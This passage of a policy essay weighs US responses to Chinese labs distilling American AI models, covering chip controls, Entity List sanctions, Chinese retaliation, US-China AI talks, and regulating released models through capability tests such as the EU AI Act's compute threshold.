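Sanctions for distillation would in principle spare a Chinese developer that never copied an American model, while the chip controls Anthropic requested would slow that developer too. Chip controls are therefore a less precise way to stop copying but a more useful way to keep China behind.

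Some policy groups want to combine measures against distillation with controls on advanced chips. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls for the White House to add measures on access to advanced chips. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that H.R. 8283 would close a loophole in the chip controls because China distils American models "instead of training its own". That overstates the case, since a developer that distils another's model still has to train its own.

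Chip controls could also encourage copying. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. The review found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for the chips they couldn't buy.

The November rules, which restrict Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad, will test this. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the rules and the labs' new defences are together delaying flagship models, including Zhipu's GLM-5.5. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the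 usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing. No one has shown that defences against distillation cause a delay that long, although Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete cutoff. Such a cutoff would slow both careful and careless developers.

### China's answer

The Chinese government defends distillation as a neutral, widely used technique, which doesn't address the labs' complaint about false accounts. Researchers at Fudan University describe the April memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls, which they attribute to American unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models. Most of the later American measures depend on nationality, which gives this view some support.

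China may also be less committed to open access than its defence suggests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreigners' access to its most advanced models.

Beijing has threatened countermeasures, which might resemble those it took in a dispute in June. After the United States expanded a separate list of companies it links to China's military, China barred its exporters from supplying dual-use goods to ten American companies, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). They included defence contractors and two rare earth producers. Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell their models in China, so other American companies would probably suffer much of any retaliation for measures that protect the labs from distillation.

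Talks in Chengdu in July did not end the dispute, and the joint advisory followed in September. Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). These agreements concern how governments and companies use AI and do not address whose outputs they may train on.

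Trump has a reason to hold back, because sanctions on Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, could put the US-China trade truce and the next planned meeting at risk. The two countries had extended the truce to 10 January 2027 and planned to meet again in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### Would sanctions reduce copying?

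The argument for sanctions is that Chinese labs gain a lot from copying and lose little when they get caught, since a banned account costs only a few dollars to replace. Just Security therefore proposes starting with the Entity List and moving up to financial sanctions if the copying continues. It prefers allowing the president to impose them, but not requiring it, so that he could offer to hold off in return for verifiable promises to stop. Such a promise from Moonshot, for example, would be hard to verify, because the lab being copied may not notice copying done through a reseller.

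Zhipu's record is also discouraging. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for reasons unrelated to distillation. Anthropic says Zhipu later copied Claude, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The listing may have slowed Zhipu by making chips harder to get, but it didn't prevent GLM-5.3, the release that best fits the labs' fears.

Skills also spread between developers after a copier publishes its model's weights, as CNAS has warned. Just Security cites similar research and accepts that sanctions on named companies can't easily reach this second round of copying. Sanctions would have to come before the release to do much good, so governments would need to act quickly and on less evidence.

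Some of the burden would fall on Americans. Cloud companies would have to check whether their customers had links to listed firms. Financial sanctions could create legal problems for companies that have built products on Chinese models, such as Harvey, whose legal model is based on Kimi K3. The House committees want the government to track where American companies use Chinese models and to support American open models as replacements. Supporting replacements would help companies that need cheap models they can alter more than tracking would. In September Congress advanced a separate bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

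### Regulating the released model

A government mainly worried about unguarded models could regulate them directly. It could require any developer, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to show before release that people can't easily misuse a model that passes a set level of skill at hacking or biology. Such a rule would cover GLM-5.3 even if Zhipu had never copied anything, and it would allow a well-guarded model trained on GPT-6.2's answers.

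The European Union already has something close to this. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, wherever the developer is based and whether or not it publishes the weights. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training is commonly estimated to take six calculations per parameter in use for each training token. For DeepSeek's V3, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold.

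A limit based on computing power works badly against distillation, which lets a developer reach the same capability with less computing. The European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, which is a better test for distilled models.

Open weights are harder to regulate. The House committees note that someone can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. Regulators would therefore have to test what a model can do after its safeguards are removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A model as good at writing exploits as GLM-5.3 could hardly pass, so for models at that level the rule would amount to a ban on publishing weights. Defenders and researchers would lose access to them too.

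A Chinese company could also ignore the rule and publish from China, and criminals could still download the file. But American and European governments have some influence over the companies that host and buy models. They could, for example, let cloud companies host a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 only if it passed the test. Washington and Beijing could use their safety channel to agree on what the test should measure.

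Moonshot would then have a commercial reason to invest in safeguards. H.R. 8283 gives it no such reason, because a Chinese developer that copied Claude would face the same vote on the Entity List whether it guarded its model carefully or took no precautions.
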